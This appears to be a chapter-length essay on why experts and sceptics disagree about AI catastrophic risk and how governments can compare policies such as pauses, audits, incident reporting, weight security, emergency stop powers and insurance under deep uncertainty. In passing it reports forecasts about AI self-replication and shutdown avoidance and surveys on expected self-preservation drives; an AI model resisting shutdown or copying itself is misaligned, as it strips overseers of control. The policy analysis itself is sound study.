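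If people disagree about policy because they disagree about facts, long and careful discussion should reduce their disagreement. In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 11 experts who were worried about AI and 11 sceptics, nine of whom were superforecasters. They spent eight weeks reading, making forecasts and arguing online and in video calls. The median sceptic put in 80 hours and the median worried participant 31. The table gives the median forecasts from the institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*.

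| Forecast | Sceptics | Worried experts |
|---|---|---|
| Existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, at the start | 0.10% | 25% |
| The same, at the end | 0.12% | 20% |
| AI better than people in over 95% of economically relevant fields by 2100 | 90% | 88% |
| Severe harm to humanity from AI within 1,000 years | 30% | 40% |
| Date when AI replaces humans as the main force shaping the future | 2450 | 2045 |

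The participants nearly agreed that very capable AI is coming, but disagreed about what would happen next and how quickly. The worried experts lowered their forecasts by five percentage points, but many participants said their forecasts had changed for reasons other than the project's arguments.

They also looked for *cruxes*, questions whose answers by 2030 would change their minds about the risk. One of the best was whether METR or a similar group would find that AI had dangerous abilities such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. On average, they expected the answer to close only 1.2 points of a 22.7-point gap, or about 5%.

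Each group had started from a different precedent. The sceptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly. The worried experts pointed out that more intelligent species have often wiped out less intelligent ones, as humans did with large mammals on most continents. Forecasters compare an event with a set of past cases, called a *reference class*, and they often have to choose among several.

*AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* quotes the psychologist Philip Tetlock on whether Greece would leave the euro. A forecaster could have compared a Greek exit with failed negotiations, withdrawals from international agreements or forced changes of currency. Tetlock thinks that even apparent black swans, such as the collapse of the Soviet Union, belong to some reference class. If so, how surprising an event looks depends partly on which precedents a forecaster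 chooses.

Social factors may also influence the choice. For both groups, one of the most informative questions was whether their own peers would change their minds. That could be sensible, since well-informed friends are a source of evidence, but it could also mean that people hold a view because their group does. The institute raises the possibility of motivated reasoning but doesn't settle the question.

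Such stubbornness also occurs outside AI. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* asked scholars who had worked with their opponents whether either side had changed its beliefs. About 34% reported some change, 24% reported none, and 41% gave complicated answers.

*Why They Disagree* (2025) analyses arguments by AI optimists and pessimists on the Lex Fridman podcast. It finds that they differ mainly in their forecasts and their ideas about cause and effect, and only secondarily in their moral views. But it covers the reasons speakers give in public, which may not be the ones that persuaded them.

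### Which comes first, the policy or the belief?

*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) is more directly relevant because it reports a survey that asked AI experts both what they believed and when they wanted AGI. Field defined AGI as AI that is better at scientific and technical research than the best human scientists. He emailed 1,090 people and got 111 responses, about two-thirds of them from academic researchers.

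The answers formed two clusters. People who saw AI as a controllable tool tended to think that future systems would have no goals of their own and that catastrophic risks were overstated. They also wanted AGI sooner. People who saw AI as an uncontrollable agent expected advanced systems to develop a drive for self-preservation, and they preferred to wait.

Respondents' policy views on when to build AGI were linked to their beliefs about a factual question, whether an off switch will work. On a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), respondents who wanted AGI soon gave the statement "we can always just turn off our AIs if they behave badly" an average of 3.4, while those who wanted it never to be built gave it 1.8.

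Trust in the off switch may well have come first, since people who trust it have less reason to delay AGI. But people who want AGI soon also have a motive to trust the switch, and one survey can't show which came first. Field's finding that the least concerned respondents knew least about AI safety is ambiguous in the same way. They may have been unconcerned because they hadn't heard the arguments, or they may not have read about the subject because it didn't worry them.

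His sample is also weak evidence about safety researchers. It included only about ten, most of them from a single fellowship in Cambridge. Only 10% of the people surveyed responded, and those with strong views may have been more likely to answer.

The two clusters overlap. In the whole sample, 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks and 43% agreed that such risks are generally overstated, so at least 20% must have agreed with both. The two views are compatible, because a risk can be smaller than people say and still deserve work.

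### What the forecasts would mean for policy

Forecasts of when AGI will arrive differ by decades. In spring 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its standing panel about AI that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* gives a median forecast of 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters, assuming such AI arrives before 2100. *AI 2027*, a scenario the AI Futures Project published in 2025, has AI overtaking the best human researchers before the end of 2027.

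If the panel's median is right, governments have more than twenty years, enough time to study the first harms, pass a law, find its faults and replace it several times. If the scenario is right, a law that takes 24 months to pass would come too late, and only protections that companies or governments can put in place within months would matter.

The median is a poor guide on its own, though, because a government also has to prepare for an early arrival. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), which reports the panel's first results, found that disagreement between experts explained only about half of the variation in their forecasts. The other half came from each expert's own uncertainty, which would remain even if they all agreed.

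A forecast of AGI is also the wrong one for many policies, because a model can be dangerous in one field long before it outperforms professionals in all of them. Astra reached OpenAI's Critical level for cyberattacks about 24 years before the panel's median date for AGI.

The panel's forecasts may be too slow. In July 2025, AI systems reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school pupils. Superforecasters had given this a 2.3% chance and domain experts 8.6%, according to the Forecasting Research Institute (2025). In *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development*, the institute also judged that recent benchmark results suggest the median expert is substantially underestimating progress.

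Such misses should make people revise their forecasts of capability, but they needn't bring the camps closer on policy. In the 2023 study, progress in many AI capabilities was not a strong crux for either group. A sceptic can accept that AI improved faster than expected and still think that killing everyone would be very hard. None of these studies measured whether better forecasts had changed anyone's preferred policy. A real incident seems to have had more effect on policy views, since the July break-ins persuaded Amodei to call for a slower pace.

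How much the forecasts matter depends on how large a policy's downsides are. Under the earlier assumption about the lives AI could save, a one-year pause is worthwhile if it cuts the chance of extinction by more than 0.075 percentage points. If, for simplicity, we treat the final medians in the 2023 study as chances of extinction, the pause would have to remove more than 60% of the median sceptic's estimated risk of 0.12%, whereas removing 0.4% of the median worried expert's estimated risk of 20% would be enough. A reporting rule with almost no downside could be worthwhile on either estimate.

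### Mixed framings and double standards

A group can call AI capability predictable and its consequences unpredictable without contradicting itself. A demographer can predict quite accurately how many eighteen-year-olds a country will have in ten years, but not how they will vote. Bengio and colleagues, for example, write that current trends are consistent with continued improvement, but that it remains uncertain whether attackers or defenders will gain more from AI in cybersecurity.

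Their contributors include people who favor very different policies. Sayash Kapoor, who opposes restrictions based on estimates of extinction risk, is in the same writing group as Atoosa Kasirzadeh, who warns of a gradual slide into collapse. The *International AI Safety Report* makes no specific policy recommendations, which probably makes it easier for people who disagree to work on it together.

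A mixed view becomes a double standard when someone demands strong evidence for the claims they dislike and accepts weak evidence for similar claims that help them. In 2024, Representative Zoe Lofgren and other members of Congress wrote to Newsom against SB 1047. In the passages that Casper and colleagues quote, they criticise its emphasis on "hypothetical risks" and say that current evidence doesn't justify the precaution. They also worry that the bill could have unintended consequences for American competitiveness. Those consequences were hypothetical too, because the bill hadn't taken effect. (The full letter may give better grounds for them.)

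Casper and colleagues compare this letter with statements from a doctor who testified about tobacco in 1965 and a scientist who argued against climate action in 1990. The wording is very similar. But people who rightly opposed a needless rule would have asked for more evidence in much the same words, so the resemblance doesn't show that the letter was wrong.

On the other side, the worried experts in the 2023 study argued that past frequencies are hard to apply to unprecedented events, according to a reader's comment on the institute's summary. Both groups reportedly agreed that this was one of the worried side's important points. The point weakens the sceptics' argument that the world usually changes slowly. But the worried experts started from the extinction of less intelligent species, which is also an argument from past frequencies. Different experts may have made the two points, though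 anyone who makes both needs to explain why one precedent applies to AI and the other doesn't.

### Disagreements that better forecasts wouldn't settle

Some disputes would remain even if everyone had the same information. *Beyond Pdoom for AI Risk*, from CSET, a think tank at Georgetown University, illustrates this with a die. You know that one side has a star and that up to three others might too. If someone asks how sure you can be of rolling a star, a reasonable answer is 1/6, but if they ask how possible a star is, the answer is 4/6. People who want evidence before regulation are in effect asking how sure we can be of harm, while supporters of precaution ask whether harm is possible.

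Whether a policy debate turns on evidence of safety or evidence of risk depends on who bears the burden of proof. Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, argues that claims of safety need stronger evidence the more severe and irreversible a failure would be. Bommasani and colleagues ask for stronger evidence of risk when a policy commits a government to more. Both standards are sensible, but they can conflict. If a model might be catastrophic and the only remedy is a costly ban, its developer may be unable to show that it is safe while its critics are also unable to justify the ban.

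The outcome that people treat as the default has a similar effect. Suppose an argument has five independent steps, each with an 80% chance of being right. If extinction requires all five, its chance is 33%, but if survival requires all five, the chance of extinction is 67%. In the 2023 study, the worried experts began their summary of their own position by saying that survival "requires many things to go right". The same reader commented that the sceptics left this point out when they summarised the worried experts' view.

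People also value delay differently. A patient hoping for a new drug loses more from a year's pause than a healthy person who expects to benefit from AI in 2050 either way, even if they agree on the risk.

People's views on who should hold the power to act depend partly on how much they trust companies and governments. The Transformer article describes three options for if-then commitments: companies make them voluntarily, governments require companies to write and keep their own, or governments write them. The article supports the second, the approach SB 1047 took. It argues that companies under competitive pressure will ignore promises that nobody enforces, but that nobody yet knows enough about dangerous capabilities to fix particular commitments in law. Someone who trusts companies more or governments less could accept every forecast in the article and still choose a different option.

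## Comparing policies when the right framing is unknown

Governments have to choose AI policies even if the camps never agree on what kind of event to expect. Officials usually *predict-then-act*, meaning they agree on the most likely future and then pick the best policy for it. According to Mengesha and colleagues, governments are preparing for AI this way, since they rank risks by likelihood and impact and test models for dangers already identified. The European Union's AI Act also relies on prediction. *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* (2025) notes that the act defines systemic risk by its "actual or reasonably foreseeable" effects, which excludes a black swan until it has happened.

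*Making Good Decisions Without Predictions* (Lempert, Popper and colleagues, 2013) acknowledges that predict-then-act works well when forecasts are accurate and uncontroversial. Otherwise people argue about the forecast instead of the policy, or they choose a policy that fails when the future turns out differently. *Robust decision making* is an alternative for *deep uncertainty*, in which the parties do not know, or cannot agree on, the right model or probabilities. Analysts start with a policy, test it in hundreds or thousands of possible futures, and find out where it fails. They then look for a policy that does tolerably well in most futures, even if it is the best in none.

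For example, in 2005 a water agency in Southern California drew up a 25-year plan that ignored climate change. Researchers at RAND, an American research organisation, later tested it under 200 sets of assumptions about the climate, the economy and the agency's ability to carry out the plan. In about 120 of them, the total cost was at least 20% above the original estimate. The high costs came from three conditions combined: at least 10% less rain, at least 3% less water seeping into the ground, and unexpectedly large climate effects on imported water. The agency could then discuss how to protect itself against that combination without first agreeing on how likely it was.

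RAND had a computer model that connected rain, aquifers and pipes to costs. Nobody has a model like that for how AI policies affect catastrophes, so comparing AI policies the same way has to start from invented numbers.

### Four policies in four worlds

Suppose a government considers four possible worlds: dangerous capabilities grow along a steady trend, a feedback loop suddenly speeds up their growth, a surprise occurs that society survives, or a surprise ruins society. The table gives an invented loss for each policy in each world, including the cost of the policy itself. The figure in brackets is the policy's *regret*, its loss minus the loss of the best policy for that world.

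| Policy | Steady trend | Feedback loop | Survivable surprise | Ruinous surprise | Worst regret | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thresholds | 10 (0) | 60 (40) | 50 (35) | 100 (50) | 50 | 55 |
| Loop monitoring, with power to slow research | 20 (10) | 20 (0) | 50 (35) | 100 (50) | 50 | 47.5 |
| Pause | 50 (40) | 50 (30) | 50 (35) | 50 (0) | 40 | 50 |
| Resilience | 25 (15) | 60 (40) | 15 (0) | 100 (50) | 50 | 50 |

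*Minimax regret* is the rule of choosing the policy whose worst regret is smallest. If *L*(*p*, *w*) is the loss from policy *p* in world *w*, the rule chooses the *p* that gives

$$\min_p \max_w \left[L(p,w)-\min_q L(q,w)\right]$$

A government that minimises its worst regret would choose the pause in this example, because the pause has a worst regret of 40 and each of the other policies has a worst regret of 50. It would choose loop monitoring if it instead gave the four worlds equal weight and minimised its average loss.

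If the government excludes the ruinous surprise, the worst regret of loop monitoring falls to 35, compared with 40 for each of the other three policies, so loop monitoring is the best choice under both rules. Yet the ruinous surprise is no harder to predict than the survivable one. The choice of policy therefore depends on whether society can recover and which rule the government uses, as well as on how predictable the danger is.

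Neither rule is neutral. Using equal weights means assuming a one-in-four chance of a ruinous surprise. Minimax regret uses no probabilities, but its result depends heavily on which worlds and policies the government lists. For example, the table has no world in which AI is harmless. If we add one where doing nothing causes no loss, the pause has a regret of 50 there and no longer leads.

### How the numbers change the answer

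If the pause causes a loss of *c* in every world instead of 50, its worst regret is *c* − 10, in the steady trend. The other policies have a regret of 100 − *c* in the ruinous world. The pause therefore has the smallest worst regret when *c* is below 55, and the lowest average loss when *c* is below 47.5. Between those values, the two rules select different policies. A modest change in the estimated benefits of AI can change whether the pause is best under either rule.

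The example also assumes that a pause always prevents ruin. Suppose it fails with probability *q*, resulting in a loss of 100. The pause's expected loss in the ruinous world is then 50 + 50*q*, which reduces the regret of every other policy there. Once *q* exceeds 20%, loop monitoring has the smallest worst regret. Someone who thinks a pause would mostly move development to hidden or foreign data centres could therefore accept every other number in the table and still reject the pause.

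The most questionable number in the table is probably the loss from ruin, which is only twice the loss from a pause. The next table shows how likely the ruinous surprise must be for a pause to have a lower expected loss than loop monitoring, if the other three worlds are equally likely.

| Loss from ruin | Probability at which a pause becomes better |
|---|---|
| 100 | 29% |
| 1,000 | 2.1% |
| 10,000 | 0.2% |

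These probabilities span most of the range over which AI experts and sceptics disagree. A method that doesn't use forecasts shows a government how much its choice depends on this dispute, but doesn't let it avoid the dispute. The method also shows which other assumptions would have to change before the government should choose differently.

### Measures meant to suit every framing

Another approach is to look for measures that people with opposed forecasts support. In November 2025, Kapoor and Narayanan, who expect gradual change, and three of the people behind the *AI 2027* scenario, who expect rapid acceleration, jointly wrote *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* for Asterisk. An AI-generated abstract lists measures that all the co-authors support, including openness from developers, independent audits and greater government capacity to track AI.

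Advocates often recommend four measures for such reasons: incident reporting, outside audits, security for model weights, and legal power to stop a system. Each has a weak point when judged by the four questions about a policy.

| Measure | Is there a sign before the harm? | Is there time to act? | Does it lower the risk? | What if it fails? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incident reporting | Yes, if smaller accidents come first | Only if someone acts before the next accident | Only if developers change something | Society has to survive the accident that nobody learned to prevent |
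| Outside audits | Only for dangers the auditors look for | Only if the audit ends before the model is in use | Yes, if the developer has to fix what they find | People may trust a dangerous system more than before |
| Weight security | It needs none | Yes, if it is in place before a theft | Yes against thieves, much less against a developer's own models | Nobody can recall stolen weights |
| Power to stop a system | It needs one | Perhaps only hours | Yes, if no copies run elsewhere | The harm continues |

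Incident reporting is useful under the trend and feedback-loop framings because it adds measurements. After a survivable surprise, it also helps others learn from what happened. If each serious accident has an independent 1-in-10 chance of being irrecoverable, there is a 90% chance of learning from at least one accident before an irrecoverable one, and a 73% chance of learning from at least three. But there is a 10% chance that the first serious accident is irrecoverable, in which case reporting it would come too late.

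Advocates of incident reporting tend to consider the work of filling in reports but not the work of interpreting them. Nuclear regulators share a standard scale for classifying accidents, and international health rules set deadlines for reporting outbreaks. Mengesha warns that AI harms often lack such clear categories, since a cyberattack might also make a biology laboratory less safe. A broad definition of an incident would overwhelm officials with trivial reports, while a narrow one would miss accidents nobody expected. Companies that look hardest for problems would also have the most to report, so punishing them for high numbers would discourage them from looking.

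Navaie checked ten papers on AI alignment for an independent replication, a third-party audit or an outside attempt to break the result, and found none. This was a small pilot with a single rater, but it suggests that such outside checks are still rare. Navaie also accepts that no finite set of tests can establish that a general-purpose system is safe.

A less obvious drawback of an audit is that it makes people more confident in the systems that pass. Suppose one in ten systems is dangerous, and an audit catches four out of five of those. Only 2% of all systems are then both dangerous and approved. But if approval leads customers to use a system five times as widely, and harm grows in proportion to use, expected harm is the same as it would be without the audit. An audit is more useful when the systems that pass it remain subject to other protections.

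Weight security comes closest to suiting every framing because it doesn't need a warning. Under the trend framing, it keeps thieves from undoing a model's refusals. It also keeps them from starting their own research loop, and it helps even if nobody foresaw what they would do with the model. But it can hamper outside audits, because auditors need access and each person with access is another possible leak. The strictest version also rules out publishing weights, which would leave defenders dependent on a few companies, the kind of single point of failure that Narayanan and Kapoor want to avoid.

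A legal power to stop an AI system costs little until someone uses it, and using it costs more as hospitals, banks and power companies come to rely on the system. Suppose that a ten-day stop costs $2 billion a day and would prevent a $100 billion disaster. A minister who compares the expected costs should order the stop if the chance of the disaster is above 20%. If dependence on the system doubles the cost of a stop, the threshold rises to 40%, so the minister would use the same power less often. Critical services therefore need to be able to run without the system, but few proposals for such a power include the cost of making that possible.

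### Insurance and *Dark Speculation*

Insurance, by contrast, can't work without a distribution of losses, and AI has no record of catastrophic failures from which an insurer could estimate one.

Losses from AI may also hit many of an insurer's clients at once. Suppose 10,000 companies each have a 1% chance per year of losing $1 million. If the losses are independent, their insurer expects about 100 claims a year, totaling $100 million, and will rarely see more than 130. If all the companies use one AI model that fails in 1% of years, the average annual loss is still $100 million, but the loss in a year when the model fails is $10 billion. To cover such a year, the insurer needs roughly 77 times the reserves it would need for 130 independent claims.

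The attacks of 11 September 2001 were such a shock to the American market for terrorism insurance. Insurers stopped covering commercial property against terrorism, and in 2002 Congress guaranteed part of the largest losses to bring that cover back. When the guarantee came up for renewal in 2007, two official bodies calculated that it would cost taxpayers money, on the assumption that without it Congress would pay nothing to uninsured owners after a large attack.

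RAND varied 17 uncertain factors over thousands of runs and came to the opposite conclusion from the official analysis. Lempert and colleagues report that the result depended mainly on the likelihood of an attack with losses above $40 billion and on how much Congress would pay the uninsured. Almost any assumption other than zero compensation would have reversed the official conclusion. A government considering whether to back AI insurance could make the same kind of comparison, since it may well come under pressure to compensate uninsured victims of an AI disaster.

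That helps the government, but an insurer still has to set a price. In *Dark Speculation*, Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025) propose building the missing distribution from stories about catastrophes that haven't happened. They base their approach on an exercise in which the terrorism programme asked insurers to estimate their losses from an imaginary car bomb in Atlanta. The scenario specified the street corner, 100 pounds of TNT, a quantity of radioactive caesium and the wind direction.

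For AI, an agency would write an equally detailed story, and a separate group of underwriters would estimate how often such an event might occur and what it would cost. The agency would combine these estimates with data on real events, publish the result and write another story. If scenario *k* happens $\lambda_k$ times a year on average and costs $\xi_k$ each time, the expected annual loss is

$$\sum_k \lambda_k\,\xi_k$$

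A disaster that costs $200 billion and happens once in 50 years adds $4 billion to the expected annual loss. An analyst who relies on past events and would think of only a quarter of such scenarios unaided leaves out $3 billion of that on average.

Separating writers from underwriters is meant to control fear as well as complacency. A vivid story can make an event seem likely, but underwriters who didn't write it may be more willing to give it a probability near zero. Carpenter and colleagues recognise that the separation fails if the underwriters are as anxious as the writers. An exaggerated estimate could then lead a regulator to prohibit or delay a useful system.

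The estimated losses also cannot be checked against actual losses until a catastrophe occurs. The model assumes that errors in the estimates average out to zero, but underwriters who read the same reports could easily make the same mistake. The model also assumes that each kind of catastrophe arrives at a constant rate once it becomes possible. That suits some surprises, but not a steady trend or a feedback loop, in which the rate should rise as AI models improve.

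A more basic assumption is that the average loss is finite. If losses follow a power law with a minimum of $1 billion, their average is $\alpha/(\alpha-1)$ billion dollars when α is above 1. That is $6 billion if α is 1.2 and $21 billion if α is 1.05, and the average is infinite if α is 1 or less. Underwriters with only imagined events to go on could hardly tell these values of α apart. The scheme cannot cover ruin at all, because no insurer would be left to pay.

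The total also leaves out events that nobody has imagined. Carpenter and colleagues admit that a long list of scenarios may make analysts too confident that they have imagined nearly everything. The scenarios may be more useful for prevention than for pricing. In one of their examples, a terrorist gets an AI model's help with a nerve agent. A request to the model could alert security agencies before anyone made the weapon, which would be useful even without an exact probability.

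A bond avoids part of the pricing problem. Mengesha suggests that companies could put up money that they forfeit if they fail to act when their own stated triggers occur. The authority would only have to establish that the trigger occurred and the company did nothing. The size of the bond still matters, because a company that expects to earn $5 billion by carrying on won't stop to save $1 billion.

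### Combining policies

Governments don't have to choose only one row of the table. Suppose that they require thresholds with wide margins and also give a regulator emergency powers to stop a system. The invented losses might be 20 in the steady trend, because early alarms waste money, 30 in the feedback loop, and 45 in the survivable surprise. In the ruinous world, suppose that the regulator acts in time in 30% of cases, and that the loss is then 50, as it is with a pause. The expected loss there is

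$$0.3 \times 50 + 0.7 \times 100 = 85$$

The combination's regrets are 10, 10, 30 and 35, so its worst regret is 35. Its average loss is 45. On these figures, it beats the pause under minimax regret and beats loop monitoring on average loss. It is not the best policy in any single world, which is typical of robust choices.

The result depends heavily on the regulator. If it acts in time in fewer than 20% of ruinous cases, the pause again has the smallest worst-case regret. The regulator must also be free to act without a failed test. Incidents, not test scores, prompted OpenAI's stops in July and September 2026, so a power that took effect only at a capability threshold might have been useless both times.

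Resilience would strengthen this combination in a way that separate rows can't show. If a hospital can work for two weeks without its AI system, an emergency stop does less harm, so the regulator can act on weaker evidence. But some policies interfere with each other. If officials rely on audits to tell them when to use the emergency power, a single mistaken audit makes both fail.

### Signposts for changing course

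A government can also start with one policy and plan how to change it. An *adaptive plan* sets out what to do now, which *signposts* to watch, and what to do if one appears. The California water agency's original plan was a fixed schedule. RAND tested a version with the same first steps, in which managers would compare projected supply and demand every five years and act if the gap grew too large. The number of high-cost cases fell from about 120 to about 30. The agency chose an adaptive plan with extra recycling and storage, which reduced the number to 25.

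Five years between checks may be reasonable for a water agency. At a doubling time of 130.8 days, AI time horizons would grow about 16,000-fold in that time. Signposts for AI would need readings every few months, and each should test an assumption behind the current policy. They might look like this:

| Assumption | Signpost that counts against it | Planned change |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities follow a steady trend | Two tests in a row show faster growth than the margins allow for | Stop at the next alarm and limit automated research |
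| A research loop is the main danger | AI does much more of the research, but progress doesn't speed up | Relax the limits on research |
| Nobody can foresee the serious accidents | Most of them match scenarios that someone filed beforehand | Spend more on specific tests and protections |
| Society recovers from each accident | Recovery takes longer each time | Stop relying on accidents as lessons |

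The third signpost would require a public collection of dated scenarios, which *Dark Speculation* could supply. Without the dates, people could claim afterwards that they had predicted an accident. The scenarios would also need to be specific, since one such as "an AI system causes serious damage" matches almost anything.

Adding signposts increases the risk of false alarms. Ten independent signposts, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm per quarter, would produce at least one false alarm in 87% of years. Acting only after the same signpost gives alarms in two consecutive quarters would reduce that to about 10%, but the government would respond a quarter later. On METR's fast trend, capabilities could double in that time. A response that starts small and grows with the evidence is a better compromise, and *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* similarly recommends that regulators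 be able to act early and scale up.

Mengesha points out that signposts also need steady funding and skilled analysts, and can otherwise become occasional check-ins that give no warning. He also cites experiments modelled on climate negotiations, in which players stopped contributing enough when they didn't know where the catastrophic threshold was, even though they wanted to cooperate. He attributes this to doubt about what the other players would do. If he is right, governments and companies should publish their planned responses along with the signposts.

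A government cannot use signposts to correct its policy after a ruinous surprise. In the table, loop monitoring does at least as well as a pause in every world except the one with such a surprise. Years without a catastrophe would seem to confirm a government's choice of monitoring, although they would provide little evidence about the danger it had left uncovered. The government would have to decide how much to give up for protection against ruin before it had such evidence.
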